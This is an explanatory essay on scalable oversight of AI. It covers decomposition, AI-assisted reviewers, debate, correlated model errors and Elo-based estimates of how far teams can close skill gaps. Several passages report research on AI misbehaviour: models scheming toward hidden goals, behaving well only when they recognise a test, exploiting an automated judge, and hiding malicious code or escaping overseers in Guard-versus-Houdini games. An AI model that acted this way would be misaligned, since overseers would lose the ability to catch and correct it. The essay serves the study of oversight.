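Mistaken exclusions cause errors in the other direction. Wang and colleagues' workers excluded the correct label between 2.8% and 5.2% of the time, depending on the dataset. If 4% of exclusions were mistaken, regardless of whether the model was right, the estimate for the 85% model would fall to 75% with four options and to 55% with ten, because the formula multiplies every match, including the false ones, by *K* − 1. Mistakes also hurt training. With one method, an image classifier reached 64% accuracy when it learned from artificial exclusions spread evenly across the wrong labels, and 35% when it learned from the workers' exclusions. Wang and colleagues found that this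 gap came mainly from the workers' mistakes, and less from the unevenness of their exclusions.

Uneven exclusions do little harm if their pattern is known. *Learning with Biased Complementary Labels* (2017) corrects for the unevenness in training by using the probability of each exclusion given the right answer. Unevenness can even help. In *Embracing Biased Transition Matrices for Complementary-Label Learning with Many Classes*, Mai, Chiang and colleagues (2026) grouped similar images and had AI models choose from the same four possible exclusions for every image in a group. On a dataset with 100 classes, a classifier trained this way reached 46% accuracy, compared with 6% with even exclusions.

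Such methods usually need a few examples with known answers to estimate the pattern. Many also assume that the pattern depends only on the right answer, not on the particular case. That may be false in medicine, where a cardiologist might easily rule out heart disease in one patient but not in another with the same illness.

### Faults between the parts

Yin and colleagues suggest that engineers could use exclusions for debugging, with each engineer confirming that a bug doesn't come from their own component. But some bugs come from the way two components interact, so every engineer could truthfully say that their component works as designed and the product would still fail. The 737 MAX crashes involved an interaction of this kind.

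The estimator has the same weakness. If none of four options is right, every specialist will say "no", and the excluded option will be the model's answer a quarter of the time. The formula then gives an accuracy of 25% on questions where the model is always wrong. Asking all four specialists about each question in a sample would reveal the problem, because none of them would say "yes" about such a question.

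Ought's judges also missed faults of this kind. Nine false claims passed under the three-quarters rule, and in eight of them the judges had overlooked missing evidence. One claim was that a reviewer was glad that a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the review emphasised the film's politics and that the reviewer was excited to see the film spread. But the reviewer wanted people to see the film's artistic treatment of history rather than its political statement. The second expert couldn't point this out, because Ought allowed only quotations as rebuttals and no quotation showed what was missing.

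An organisation can make someone responsible for checking how the parts fit together, but there may be many combinations to check. Ten parts form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, and the parts in any of these could interact badly. Splitting the task was meant to remove the need for anyone to understand the whole, but whoever chooses which combinations to examine still needs some of that understanding.

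### Errors along a chain

One mistake can ruin a conclusion that depends on every step in a chain, whereas a group searching for the same fault needs only one member to find it. If each of *n* steps is independently right with probability *p*, the whole chain is right with probability *p*^*n*. When *p* is 95%, that is 60% for ten steps and 8% for 50.

The research group EleutherAI measured this on GPT-3, a language model from 2020, using arithmetic problems with brackets inside brackets. The model either answered all at once or worked through one operation at a time:

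| Levels of nesting | Correct, one operation at a time | Correct, all at once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 15% |
| 2 | 39% | 4% |
| 3 | 17% | 2% |

Splitting helped at every level, but accuracy still fell quickly as the problems got deeper. Current models do such arithmetic easily, but the same thing will happen on any task whose steps aren't perfectly reliable.

Checking each step can help a great deal. If a second person finds and fixes 80% of the errors in a chain whose steps are 95% reliable, each step becomes 99% reliable, and a 50-step chain is right 61% of the time instead of 8%. This works only if the checker can recognise an error from that step alone.

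### When the parts are still hard to judge

Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, think this often won't be possible in AI safety research. They consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps study whether the next one is safe. Researchers would combine the results into an estimate of the chance that the new model is *scheming*, or covertly pursuing a hidden goal. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this estimate could be badly wrong even if none of the agents doing the research are scheming.

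Some questions have no clear standard for a right answer, and people's judgement about them is systematically flawed. Training agents to win human approval on these questions leaves in place the errors that reviewers don't notice. Agents may also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for, such as giving a test file a name that reveals to the model that it is being tested for scheming. Many sciences correct their errors by trying ideas out, but here an undiscovered mistake could lead to the release of a dangerous system.

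Splitting the assessment into parts doesn't remove these judgements. One part might require deciding how much an experiment on a deliberately flawed model reveals about the new model. Experts could agree on every measurement and still disagree on this question. If they misjudge it, any assessment that relies on the experiment could be wrong.

The parts can also be hard to combine. Suppose each of ten studies has a 50% chance of missing a scheming model. If their failures are unrelated, all ten will miss it about 0.1% of the time. But if there is a 20% chance that the studies share a false assumption that makes them all fail, the chance that all ten miss it is at least 20%. Someone who checked each study separately might find nothing wrong. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing oversight methods, including debate between AI systems, don't have a good way to handle correlated failures.

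They concede that splitting a task is still useful as long as each part is easier for people to judge correctly than the whole, but consider it an open question how often this is true in safety research. Easier parts may not be enough, though, because errors accumulate. Suppose experts judge a whole question correctly 60% of the time, and it splits into five parts that must all be judged correctly. If they judge each part correctly 85% of the time, with unrelated mistakes, they will get all five right only 44% of the time. They would need about 90% on each part to match the original 60%.

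Overseers could measure the effect of dividing a task before relying on it. Bowkis and colleagues propose testing oversight methods on non-experts, using questions that experts can already answer and whose parts are linked in complicated ways. Such a test could compare people who judge the whole question with people who judge only the parts. This could show whether splitting the question reduces mistakes or just moves them to the step where someone combines the answers.

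## Giving overseers AI assistance

A reviewer who has no colleague in the right field can ask an AI model instead. The model can provide some information on almost every subject and costs far less than a second specialist, so one person with AI might replace a team. This is harder in oversight than in most office work, because the AI that produced the work may be better at the task than the reviewer, and the assistant may be the same model or a closely related one.

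### One person with AI against two without

*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 791 employees of Procter & Gamble, a consumer goods company. In 2024 each spent a day developing a proposal for a real need in their own business unit, such as a new product or new packaging. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs of one commercial and one technical specialist, with or without a chatbot based on GPT-4. Experts then rated the quality of the proposals without knowing which ones involved AI.

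Compared with individuals without AI, pairs without AI scored 0.24 standard deviations higher, individuals with AI 0.37 higher, and pairs with AI 0.39 higher. One person with AI did at least as well as two people without it, and adding a colleague raised the average score by almost nothing once someone had AI. AI also supplied some of the missing expertise. Technical staff working alone without AI tended to propose technical ideas and commercial staff commercial ones, but this difference disappeared when they used AI. Proposals written with AI were more than twice as long, which may have impressed the raters.

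Participants wrote five ideas and then chose one to develop, and this choice is the part of the experiment most like oversight. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about 50% of the time, compared with about 37% for people with AI and 20% for a random pick. People with AI still ended up with better proposals, because their initial ideas were better. But the chatbot seems to have been a poor substitute for a colleague in judging ideas. The paper suggests that chatbots tend to affirm what people propose, whereas colleagues object. Some participants may not have asked the chatbot for help with the choice at all.

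### Sandwiching

To test whether AI helps people judge things they don't understand, researchers need tasks that somebody does understand. In 2021 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a design called *sandwiching*, which uses a model that is better at a task than most people but worse than experts:

1. Non-experts try to get reliable answers from the model, by questioning or training it. They can't consult experts or anything experts have written.
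2. They stop when they are confident in the results.
3. Experts check how well they did.
4. The researchers improve the method and try again.

People with no medical training might try to make a model give only sound medical advice, and doctors would then grade the advice. If their method works without the doctors' help, it may also work on a future AI that no expert can check.

Bowman and colleagues tried a simplified version in 2022. An answer key replaced the experts, and participants could only chat with the model. The participants also saw the right answer after each question, which real overseers wouldn't.

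| Who answered | Exam questions | Reading questions with a time limit |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57% | 49% |
| Four people alone, voting | 66% | 50% |
| The model alone, with the best prompting | 66% | 67% |
| One person with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Four people with the model, voting | 78% | 86% |
| Experts, estimated | 90% | 94% |

The votes gave more weight to confident participants. One person with the model beat four people without it on both tasks. But the two high scorers whom the researchers left out did better without AI than the other four did with AI and a vote, so finding the right person could have helped as much as giving everyone an assistant.

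Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the exam data and found that assisted participants were less accurate when they had longer conversations with the model. They suspect that much of the gain came from people answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest.

A rough calculation is consistent with participants deferring to the model when they didn't know the answer. Someone who knows 43% of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest will score about 57%, as participants did alone. If that person accepts the model's answers instead of guessing, and the model gets 57% of those questions right (its score with simple prompting), the total is 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57, or about 75%. Assisted participants scored the same. On the reading questions, the calculation gives 72%, which is lower than assisted participants scored,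 so they probably did more than defer. For instance, they could ask the model for a quotation and look it up in the passage.

This strategy doesn't require any ability to find the model's mistakes, and it stops working once the model knows everything the person knows.

### Checking a model that is usually right

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with questions about law, medicine and Lojban (a constructed language). Few participants could answer the questions alone. Each question had two possible answers. The model was right 75% of the time, and participants knew it was right "most of the time, but not all of the time".

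In the first experiment, 192 people answered four questions each. They got 55% right before chatting with the model and 71% afterwards, but would have scored 75% by accepting all its answers. Each person faced one question that the model had got wrong, and 72 of the 192 answered it correctly. The overall score implies that participants also rejected about 100 of the model's 576 right answers, so they introduced more errors than they corrected. They also contributed little to 20 of the 72 corrections, because the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation.

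Half of the participants first read arguments the model had written for both answers. This didn't significantly improve their overall accuracy, but they did better on the questions the model had got wrong. An overseer who mainly needs to catch errors might care more about the second result, although the researchers had not planned that comparison.

The second experiment gave people more time. Each of 106 freelancers answered 48 questions, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. They saw the AI's answer and reasoning before they began. Half also received a list of things to look up, written by the same AI. Those with the list got 73% right, and those without it got 74%. Experts judged that only about 40% of the AI's suggestions were likely to help.

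On average, doing research made participants more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes. An argument for a false conclusion can contain many true claims, and someone who confirms some of them may become more confident in the conclusion.

Ten other people did the research without seeing any AI answers. They averaged 73%, and two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 assisted participants. The group is too small to show that people do better without AI, but 20 minutes of research was enough for some of them to do well.

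Participants in both experiments gave their own answer first, but this didn't prevent the problem. Most had little idea of the answer at that point, and a first judgement is a useful check only if the reviewer knows enough to make one.

### Combinations against the better of the two

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever was better. Combinations tended to outperform the better of the two when that was people, and to do worse than it when that was the AI.

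Most of those systems were older than today's chatbots. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covered 420 papers on generative AI and found the same pattern. People with AI scored 0.53 standard deviations higher than people alone, but 0.35 lower than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The second figure is less certain because only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone. Both figures also rely on AI agents that did the searching, reading and data extraction, and the researchers checked only small samples of this work by hand.

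Recchia and colleagues' first experiment shows how such losses arise. When the AI is right more often than the person, the person is more likely to be wrong whenever the two disagree, unless the person has some way to tell which answers to doubt.

This is bad news for companies that add a human reviewer to improve average results, but it is less damaging for oversight. Where the AI is better, matching "the better of the two" means accepting everything it produces, which an overseer can't do while checking whether the AI is trustworthy. A reviewer who delays ten good decisions and stops one disastrous one may be worth having even though they lower the average score.

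Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. This is only a correlation across studies, but it suggests giving the reviewer a narrower job than reconsidering the AI's whole answer.

### Debate

A reviewer who chats with an AI has to find its mistakes. In debate, a second AI has an incentive to point them out:

1. Two AI debaters receive a question and defend opposing answers.
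2. Each gives an opening argument.
3. In later rounds, each can attack the other's claims and reply to attacks.
4. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner.
5. If developers use the debate for training, they reward the winner.

Irving and colleagues hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie, so that honest arguments would tend to win.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tested AI debate with non-expert human judges, who chose between two claims about little-known science and technology, such as the history of supersonic airliners. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated in three turns of up to 100 words each. By design, about half the judges began with a false belief about the general topic. For comparison, other judges questioned a single AI adviser that argued for an assigned answer, right or wrong.

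| Procedure | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| One judge, single adviser | 51% | 49% |
| One judge, debate | 41% | 58% |
| Group of judges, debate, then a majority vote | 43% | 63% |
| Group of judges, debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 46% | 65% |

Debate raised single judges' accuracy from 41% to 58%, but guessing would have scored 50%. More than half of the gain could therefore have come from judges giving up false beliefs without learning the truth. Only about 90 people were in that condition, too few to show that 58% is better than guessing.

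Voting raised the score further, as one would expect if different things misled different judges. Groups that discussed the debate after reading it did not improve, with an accuracy of 63% before the discussion and 62% after.

Judges' confidence also helped predict whether they were right. When judges were at least 85% confident after a debate, they were right 75% of the time, but they were that confident in only 28% of judgements. An organisation could accept those verdicts and send the others to more reviewers, provided the debaters had not learned to make people confident in false answers.

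### A single critique

A shorter procedure may provide much of the benefit. One AI proposes an answer, a critic agrees or disagrees and gives reasons, and the judge decides whether the answer is right. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this on programming problems and visual logic puzzles, with weaker AI models as judges. It compared this procedure with one in which the judge saw only the proposer's defence of its answer.

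The critic helped in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and the judge rejected about as many right answers as before. These critics were clearly better than their judges at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judges checked the critics' claims. In the other two pairings, the critic and judge were about equally good at this, and the judges mostly treated the critique as one more opinion. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference in any pairing.

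Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a critique, like a human reviewer's objections, plausibly helps most when the judge can test it.

A good AI critic could replace a fairly large team of human reviewers. Suppose a reviewer working alone finds 10% of faults, a critic finds 60%, and the reviewer can confirm 80% of the critic's valid objections. If the reviewer and critic search independently, the reviewer will catch 53% of faults with the critic's help. Matching that without the critic would take about seven such reviewers searching independently. Critics also raise false objections, so the gain disappears if the reviewer can't confirm which ones are valid.

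### Letting the AIs settle it

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) replaced the contest with cooperation. Two AI advisers who disagree look for the *crux*, the specific premise or step their disagreement depends on. Each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They repeat this until they agree, for up to five rounds, and a judge reads the transcript.

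The judges were small AI models, and the test used 620 expert-level questions on which exactly one of the two advisers had started with the right answer.

| Procedure | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 20% |
| Debate | 49% |
| Two separate advisers, no interaction | 57% |
| Collaborative resolution | 62% |
| For comparison: the better adviser's own answers | 65% |

Debate did no better than picking one of the two advisers' answers at random. Cooperation did better, but the judge contributed very little. The advisers reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and one of the judges, GPT-4o-mini, accepted almost everything they agreed on. The advisers settled on the wrong answer in more than a third of cases. A judge who knew which adviser was better would have been slightly more accurate by always trusting that one.

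With stronger judges, debate did slightly better. That makes sense, because a judge who can follow an argument learns more from two advisers who keep disagreeing than from two who have come to agree. Jiang and colleagues also assume that the advisers are honest. An overseer who doubts this should treat quick agreement as weak evidence, and would probably do better to ask for the crux and check it independently.

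### When assistants make the same mistakes

All these methods depend on the assistant noticing the overseen model's mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) argues that similarity between models weakens this kind of check. If two models learned from much of the same text, one may accept the other's mistakes as correct.

Suppose the overseen model answers 80 of 100 two-option questions correctly, and an assistant answers the same questions without seeing the model's answers. Any disagreement counts as an objection.

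| Assistant | Model's 20 errors that it flags | Model's 80 right answers that it disputes | Chance that the model is right when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% accurate, unrelated mistakes | 16 | 16 | 94% |
| 80% accurate, mostly the same mistakes | 4 | 4 | 83% |
| 70% accurate, unrelated mistakes | 14 | 24 | 90% |

The similar assistant looks better in everyday use because it raises few false alarms, but its agreement adds almost no evidence that an answer is right, since the model was already right 80% of the time. Nine copies of it would flag the same four errors. Adding more human judges also soon stops helping when their errors are correlated. A less accurate assistant that makes different mistakes catches more than three times as many errors, but it also raises many more objections for someone to check.

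The October 2026 debate study found signs of this in panels of AI judges. Panels of Claude Sonnet 4 copies were no more accurate with seven members than with three. When seven copies discussed a debate, their accuracy fell from 51% to 48%, which could be chance. Seven-member panels drawn from several models improved from 58% to 64%.

In the seven-member panels of copies, judges in the minority abandoned right answers more often (17% of the time) than wrong ones (9%). In the mixed panels, they abandoned wrong answers more often (28%) than right ones (11%). The researchers had also given the members of mixed panels different personas, so the variety of models may not explain the whole difference.

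An assistant from a different company may still make the same mistakes as the overseen model, since the language models in Zöller and colleagues' study tended to make similar mistakes despite coming from several developers. Overseers would learn more by collecting known errors by the overseen model and counting how many each candidate assistant finds. An assistant's score on a general test doesn't show this.

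### Automating a panel's judgement

An organisation can also use AI to apply human experts' standards to more work than the experts could read. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Forum AI builds automated judges for this purpose. Senior experts assess real AI outputs and explain their reasoning in interviews. Staff turn the explanations into written standards, which other experts use to label a set of examples. Engineers then adjust an AI judge until its labels match the experts', and test it on examples they had set aside.

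The first application was AI answers about the news. Agreement between experts is measured on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AI judge's F1 score also has a maximum of 1, and both missed cases and false alarms lower it.

| What the judge assesses | Agreement between two experts | AI judge against the experts' final labels |
|---|---|---|
| Type of source | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Whether a state controls the source | 0.69 | 0.97 |
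| Whether the answer is politically neutral | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Direction of any political lean | 0.65 | 0.79 |

The company also asked two AI coding agents to write their own standards for source quality without seeing the experts' standards or labels. The expert-guided judge's agreement with the experts on which sources were bad was 0.79 on a similar scale, compared with 0.03 and 0.30 for the two agents. The comparison favours the guided judge because the experts' standards defined what counted as a bad source, but it does show that a capable model won't necessarily guess what a particular panel means by quality.

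Such a judge makes a panel's opinion cheaper to get, but no better informed. If the experts can't tell whether a proof is sound, their labels won't teach an AI to tell either. Senior experts also settled every disagreement between the two labellers, so the judge gives one verdict where the panel might have been split. Automated reviews all repeat the same panel's blind spots, whereas the blind spots of many human reviewers would differ at least slightly.

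Another risk is that a model trained to score well with the automated judge may learn to exploit cases where the judge's verdicts differ from the experts'. The test scores in the table wouldn't reveal this, because they come from ordinary answers. A developer could detect it by regularly sending the panel a random sample of the answers the judge rated highly and checking whether the experts still agree.

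## How large a skill gap a team can close

Whether a team is good enough to oversee an AI depends on how much better it is than its members and on how far ahead of them the AI is. *Elo ratings*, which chess players use to measure skill, put both on one scale. The difference between two players' ratings predicts their results. A player rated *d* points above an opponent has an expected score of

1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)),

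where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. For the weaker player, *d* is negative. A typical club player might have a rating of 1,600, a master 2,300 and the world's best player a little over 2,800.

Someone 400 points behind has an expected score of 9%. If that person joins a team that plays 100 points better, the expected score rises to 15%. The table shows other combinations:

| How far the team's best member is behind | No team gain | Gain of 100 | Gain of 200 | Gain of 400 |
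|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 points | 24% | 36% | 50% | 76% |
| 400 points | 9% | 15% | 24% | 50% |
| 800 points | 1% | 2% | 3% | 9% |

Every 400 Elo points multiply the odds of winning by ten, and every 100 points by about 1.8. Test scores can be put on the same scale by treating each question as an opponent that a person beats by answering correctly. The vote of nine judges that raised accuracy from 60% to 73% was a gain of about 105 points. Pooling nine users' diagnoses in Barnett and colleagues' study produced a gain of about 220.

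On this scale, MAI-DxO was about 375 points ahead of the generalist doctors with reference materials. A gain of 220 points would raise those doctors' score from 36% to 67%, compared with the earlier estimate of 75%. The two estimates differ because neither method is based on data about how well pooling works for cases this hard.

### What voting adds in chess and Go

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) trained small language models to predict the next move in online chess games between people. Each model's training data included only games by players below a certain rating. When such a model always plays the move it predicts as most likely, it roughly imitates a vote among those players.

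The model trained on players rated up to 1,000 played at about 1,450 to 1,500, and the one trained on players up to 1,300 also reached about 1,500. The model trained on players up to 1,500 gained nothing. Zhang and colleagues think this is because weak players blunder in different ways, so their mistakes cancel out, while better players make more similar choices. They add that this kind of voting removes errors, and that their results give no evidence of ideas beyond the reach of a human expert.

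Programs that vote on real moves gain less. In *Multi-agent Team Formation*, Marcolino, Jiang and Tambe had different Go programs vote on each move against Fuego, the strongest of them. The team won 17% more often than Fuego did against the same opponent. If Fuego wins half its games against itself, the team would win about 58%, a gain of about 60 Elo points.

The team could beat its best member, Fuego, because the weaker programs were better in some positions. Each weaker program was more likely than Fuego to find the best move in 17% to 26% of the 100 positions tested. Marcolino and colleagues prove that a mixed team can't beat copies of its best member unless another member is better than it in at least one kind of position. They also give an example in which five players are each right in only two or three of four positions, but the team's vote is right in all four because each position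 has three players who get it right.

AlphaZero, a program far stronger than any human at chess, also gained from teamwork. *Diversifying AI* (2023) trained a team of AlphaZero variants that played differently and used a search method to choose among them. The team was 50 Elo points stronger than ordinary AlphaZero, but its best member alone was 30 points stronger.

| Group | Compared with | Gain in points |
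|---|---|---|
| Imitated vote of players rated up to 1,000 | The highest-rated of them | 450 to 500 |
| Imitated vote of players rated up to 1,300 | The highest-rated of them | About 200 |
| Imitated vote of players rated up to 1,500 | The highest-rated of them | None |
| Different Go programs | The strongest program | About 60 |
| AlphaZero variants | Ordinary AlphaZero | 50 |

The large gains came from weak players who made scattered mistakes. A panel of leading experts is probably more like the groups at the bottom of the table, so it seems reasonable to guess that voting would add 50 to 200 points. Against an AI 400 points ahead, that would raise the expected score from 9% to between 12% and 24%.

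Voting can also make a group worse than its best member. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026) tested every trio from pools of 20 to 30 language models on three sets of questions. The majority vote beat the best member in 10%, 5% and 0.6% of trios, respectively. On average, the other two members outvoted a correct best member about three to four times as often as they corrected a wrong one.

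A group can do better if someone can pick out its best answer. In *When Agents Disagree* (2026), a team of different models with an AI judge choosing among their answers beat a team of copies of one model on 38 of 42 tasks and tied on the other four. When the mixed team voted instead, its advantage disappeared.

### Groups against a stronger player

In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world's leading chess player, played a single game over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who chose each move by vote. Another champion, Anatoly Karpov, had easily beaten an online crowd three years earlier, so the organisers of Kasparov's game set up a discussion forum and recruited four strong young players to recommend moves. The crowd also used chess programs. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, and said he had never put so much effort into a game.

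The crowd increasingly worked like a team with a coordinator, so the game tested organised analysis more than voting. Irina Krush, one of the four advisers, kept a record of promising moves and the replies that refuted them, and updated it with suggestions from the forum and from stronger players. Voters followed her recommendation on every move from the 10th to the 50th, even when the other three advisers all preferred a different move.

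A larger crowd later drew with Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-ranked player. Michigan Public (2025) reports that about 143,000 people took part over six and a half weeks. They had five coaches but nearly lost the game early on. *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players*, by TarjeiJS, reports that 35% voted on the fifth move for a blunder that would have lost a piece, and a safe move won by only about 700 votes.

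Two games, one lost and one drawn, are far too few to estimate a rating. A team 200 points weaker than its opponent has an expected score of 24%, so an occasional draw wouldn't be surprising, and a team of equal strength would still lose some games. The two crowds also had different amounts of help. But both games show that a group can challenge a much stronger player if it has good advisers and plenty of time.

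Five Go world champions had less success in 2017, when they played DeepMind's AlphaGo as a team and consulted on every move. They had two and a half hours for the game, then a minute per move in overtime, and resigned after 254 moves. That week AlphaGo also beat the world's top player, Ke Jie, in all three of their games.

The team may not have gained much from consulting. The players were in a light-hearted mood, and in overtime one of them reportedly chose the moves almost alone. But the gap was probably too big for better teamwork to matter. DeepMind said this version of AlphaGo was three stones stronger than the one that had beaten Lee Sedol, so the older version would need a head start of about three stones for an even game. If AlphaGo was 800 Elo points ahead of the best professional, a team gain of 200 points would have raised the team's expected score from 1% to only 3%.

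### Elo ratings for oversight

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, applied Elo ratings to games that imitate oversight, in which a *Guard* tries to catch or stop a *Houdini*. Language models of different strengths played both roles against each other. The researchers used the win rates to give each model a Guard rating and a Houdini rating for each game, then compared these with the model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers.

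"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" predicts that a model's rating in each game stays flat while the model is too weak to play, rises in a straight line with general ability, and flattens again once more ability no longer helps. Ratings in a simple counting game roughly followed this pattern. In the four oversight games, if the Houdinis' line is steeper than the Guards', oversight gets harder as models improve, even when both sides gain general ability at the same rate.

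| Game | The Guard's task | As general ability rose | Guard's success with a general gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers discuss and vote to find a hidden killer | Both roles improved, Guards faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge decides which of two debaters is right | Judges improved, debaters didn't | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Decide, by majority of five judgements, whether a program hides a malicious function | Both roles improved, Houdinis faster | 10.0% |
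| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | Guards improved, Houdinis hardly changed | 9.4% |

A judge who guessed would be right half the time, so the debate result is less impressive than it looks. Stronger models were better at writing malicious functions that worked, but those functions were no more likely to fool the Guard than working ones from weaker models, which makes the hidden code result a little less worrying than it seems.

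The success rates are also extrapolations, because no two models were 400 points apart. Their general ratings ranged from 1,103 to 1,377, so Engels and colleagues extended the fitted lines to reach that gap. Two of the games used groups of five as overseers, but the experiments didn't vary the group's size, so they can't show how much using a group helped.

#### A chain of overseers

The success rates in the table already assume the best number of intermediate overseers. A trusted overseer checks a slightly stronger AI, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a stronger one, and so on. Each step covers a smaller skill gap, but every step has to succeed.

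Suppose the final AI is *g* points ahead of the first overseer in general ability, and that a Guard is *a* points better at the game than a Houdini of the same general ability. If both game ratings rise one for one with general ability, a chain of *n* equal steps succeeds with probability

(1 + 10^((*g*/*n* − *a*)/400))^(−*n*).

In both columns below, a single overseer has a 9% chance of success:

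| Links in the chain | Even game, gap of 400 | Game favours the overseer by 400, gap of 800 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 6% | 25% |
| 4 | 2% | 33% |
| 8 | 0.1% | 27% |

In the even game, a small gap is enough to leave each link with less than a 50% chance of success, so adding links makes failure more likely. In the game that favours the overseer, four links work much better than one, but eight are too many because the small risks at each link add up. The chain still fails two times out of three.

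If a human team served as the first overseer and teamwork added 100 points, the four-link chain's chance of success would rise only from 33% to 37%, because the team would help with just the first link. The formula assumes that links fail independently, but an AI that got past one overseer might deliberately help the next AI do the same. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that dependence between links could reduce errors or make them worse.

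### Where oversight differs from a contest

Contests may make oversight look harder than it is. A chess team has to find a good reply to every move, and one blunder can lose the game. In oversight, the AI may be the side that loses by making one mistake. Suppose it hides 40 faults in a large project and reviewers have an independent 5% chance of noticing each. They will notice at least one 87% of the time, and one may be enough to stop the project. Overseers can also choose what to inspect and take longer over the parts that matter most. If they can't follow the work, they can reject it and ask for something simpler, which a chess player can't do with an opponent's move.

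Choosing between moves can also be easier than finding them. Althöfer (1998) had two chess programs each list their best moves and then picked one from the lists. Althöfer was an amateur, but he and the programs beat the grandmaster Arthur Yusupov 5–3 in a form of chess with shuffled starting positions. That score corresponds to a lead of about 90 rating points, although eight games are too few to measure it well. Both programs were designed to win, whereas an overseer choosing between suggestions from AIs that might be dishonest has a harder job.

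In other ways, contests make oversight look easier than it is. A chess game has a clear result, but overseers often don't find out whether they were right, so an organisation can't calculate a rating for them from their everyday work. An AI that recognises a test might also behave well during it and badly elsewhere, which would lead the organisation to overestimate its ability to catch bad behaviour.

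The Houdinis in the oversight games cheated because the researchers prompted them to, and the Guards knew what to look for. Real overseers may not know which kind of misbehaviour to expect, or whether there is any. But Engels and colleagues say the malicious functions in their programs were often obvious to humans, so people might have done better than the AI Guards.

### When adding people closes the gap

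A team's gain isn't a fixed number of points. It depends on how well its members can judge the work, and so on how large the gap is. Suppose reviewers have to choose between accepting and rejecting a piece of work, and each forms an impression with some random error. With an error correlation of 0.3, averaging the impressions of an unlimited crowd cuts the variance of the error to 30% of one reviewer's. The table shows the effect, assuming errors follow a bell curve:

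| One reviewer is right | Unlimited crowd is right | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 94% | 230 |
| 60% | 68% | 60 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 40% | 32% | −60 |

Pooling therefore helps most when reviewers can already judge the work fairly well. As the AI gets better at hiding its mistakes, reviewers become less accurate on flawed work, and adding more reviewers helps less. Once they are wrong more often than right, adding reviewers widens the gap.

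When a team searches for faults instead of voting, one reviewer's discovery is enough, provided that reviewer can demonstrate the fault to the others. If each reviewer has a 10% chance of finding a fault, five independent reviewers gain about 320 points over one, and 20 gain about 725. Twenty reviewers who each miss most faults could therefore close a gap that no number of voters would. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) draws a similar contrast for repeated answers from one AI model. With enough attempts, a vote settles on the most common answer, even if it is wrong, whereas choosing the best attempt succeeds if any of them is right.

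Even in a search for faults, adding reviewers doesn't help find the ones nobody can see, and it helps less than these figures suggest if reviewers tend to find the same faults.

An organisation can test its reviewers on planted errors to find out which situation it is in. If most reviewers accept the flawed work and nobody can point to a fault, a bigger panel won't help. If one in ten finds a fault and can prove it, hiring 20 reviewers may be worthwhile.

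## Institutions that check AI work: panels, proof checkers and outside assessors

If an organisation's reviewers can't find the faults in a piece of AI work, it can hire more reviewers. It can also look for specialists elsewhere, ask for the work in a form that a computer can check, get outsiders to repeat the checks, or wait. In November 2026 a group of cryptographers did most of these things with a result from Anthropic that few people could have judged alone.

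### Two weeks with a lattice attack

Much of the encryption designed to withstand quantum computers hides secrets in lattices, grids with hundreds of dimensions. NIST, the US standards agency, built its standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA on structured lattices, whose regular patterns make them efficient. An internal Claude model found a quantum algorithm that exploits these patterns.

A wrong verdict on Anthropic's lattice cryptography results could have done harm in either direction. Chrome, Safari, Signal and iMessage already use ML-KEM, according to Ryan (2026) in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, an analysis from the security firm Trail of Bits. But Ryan also warns that people who rush to replace their encryption may make mistakes that expose their data.

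On 16 November Anthropic shared its results with several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a newly formed panel of 21 experts (Newsroom America, *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected*, 2026). The panel published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) two weeks later, on the day Anthropic released its papers. It concluded that the algorithm is far too slow to threaten the standards now, but that someone will probably improve it.

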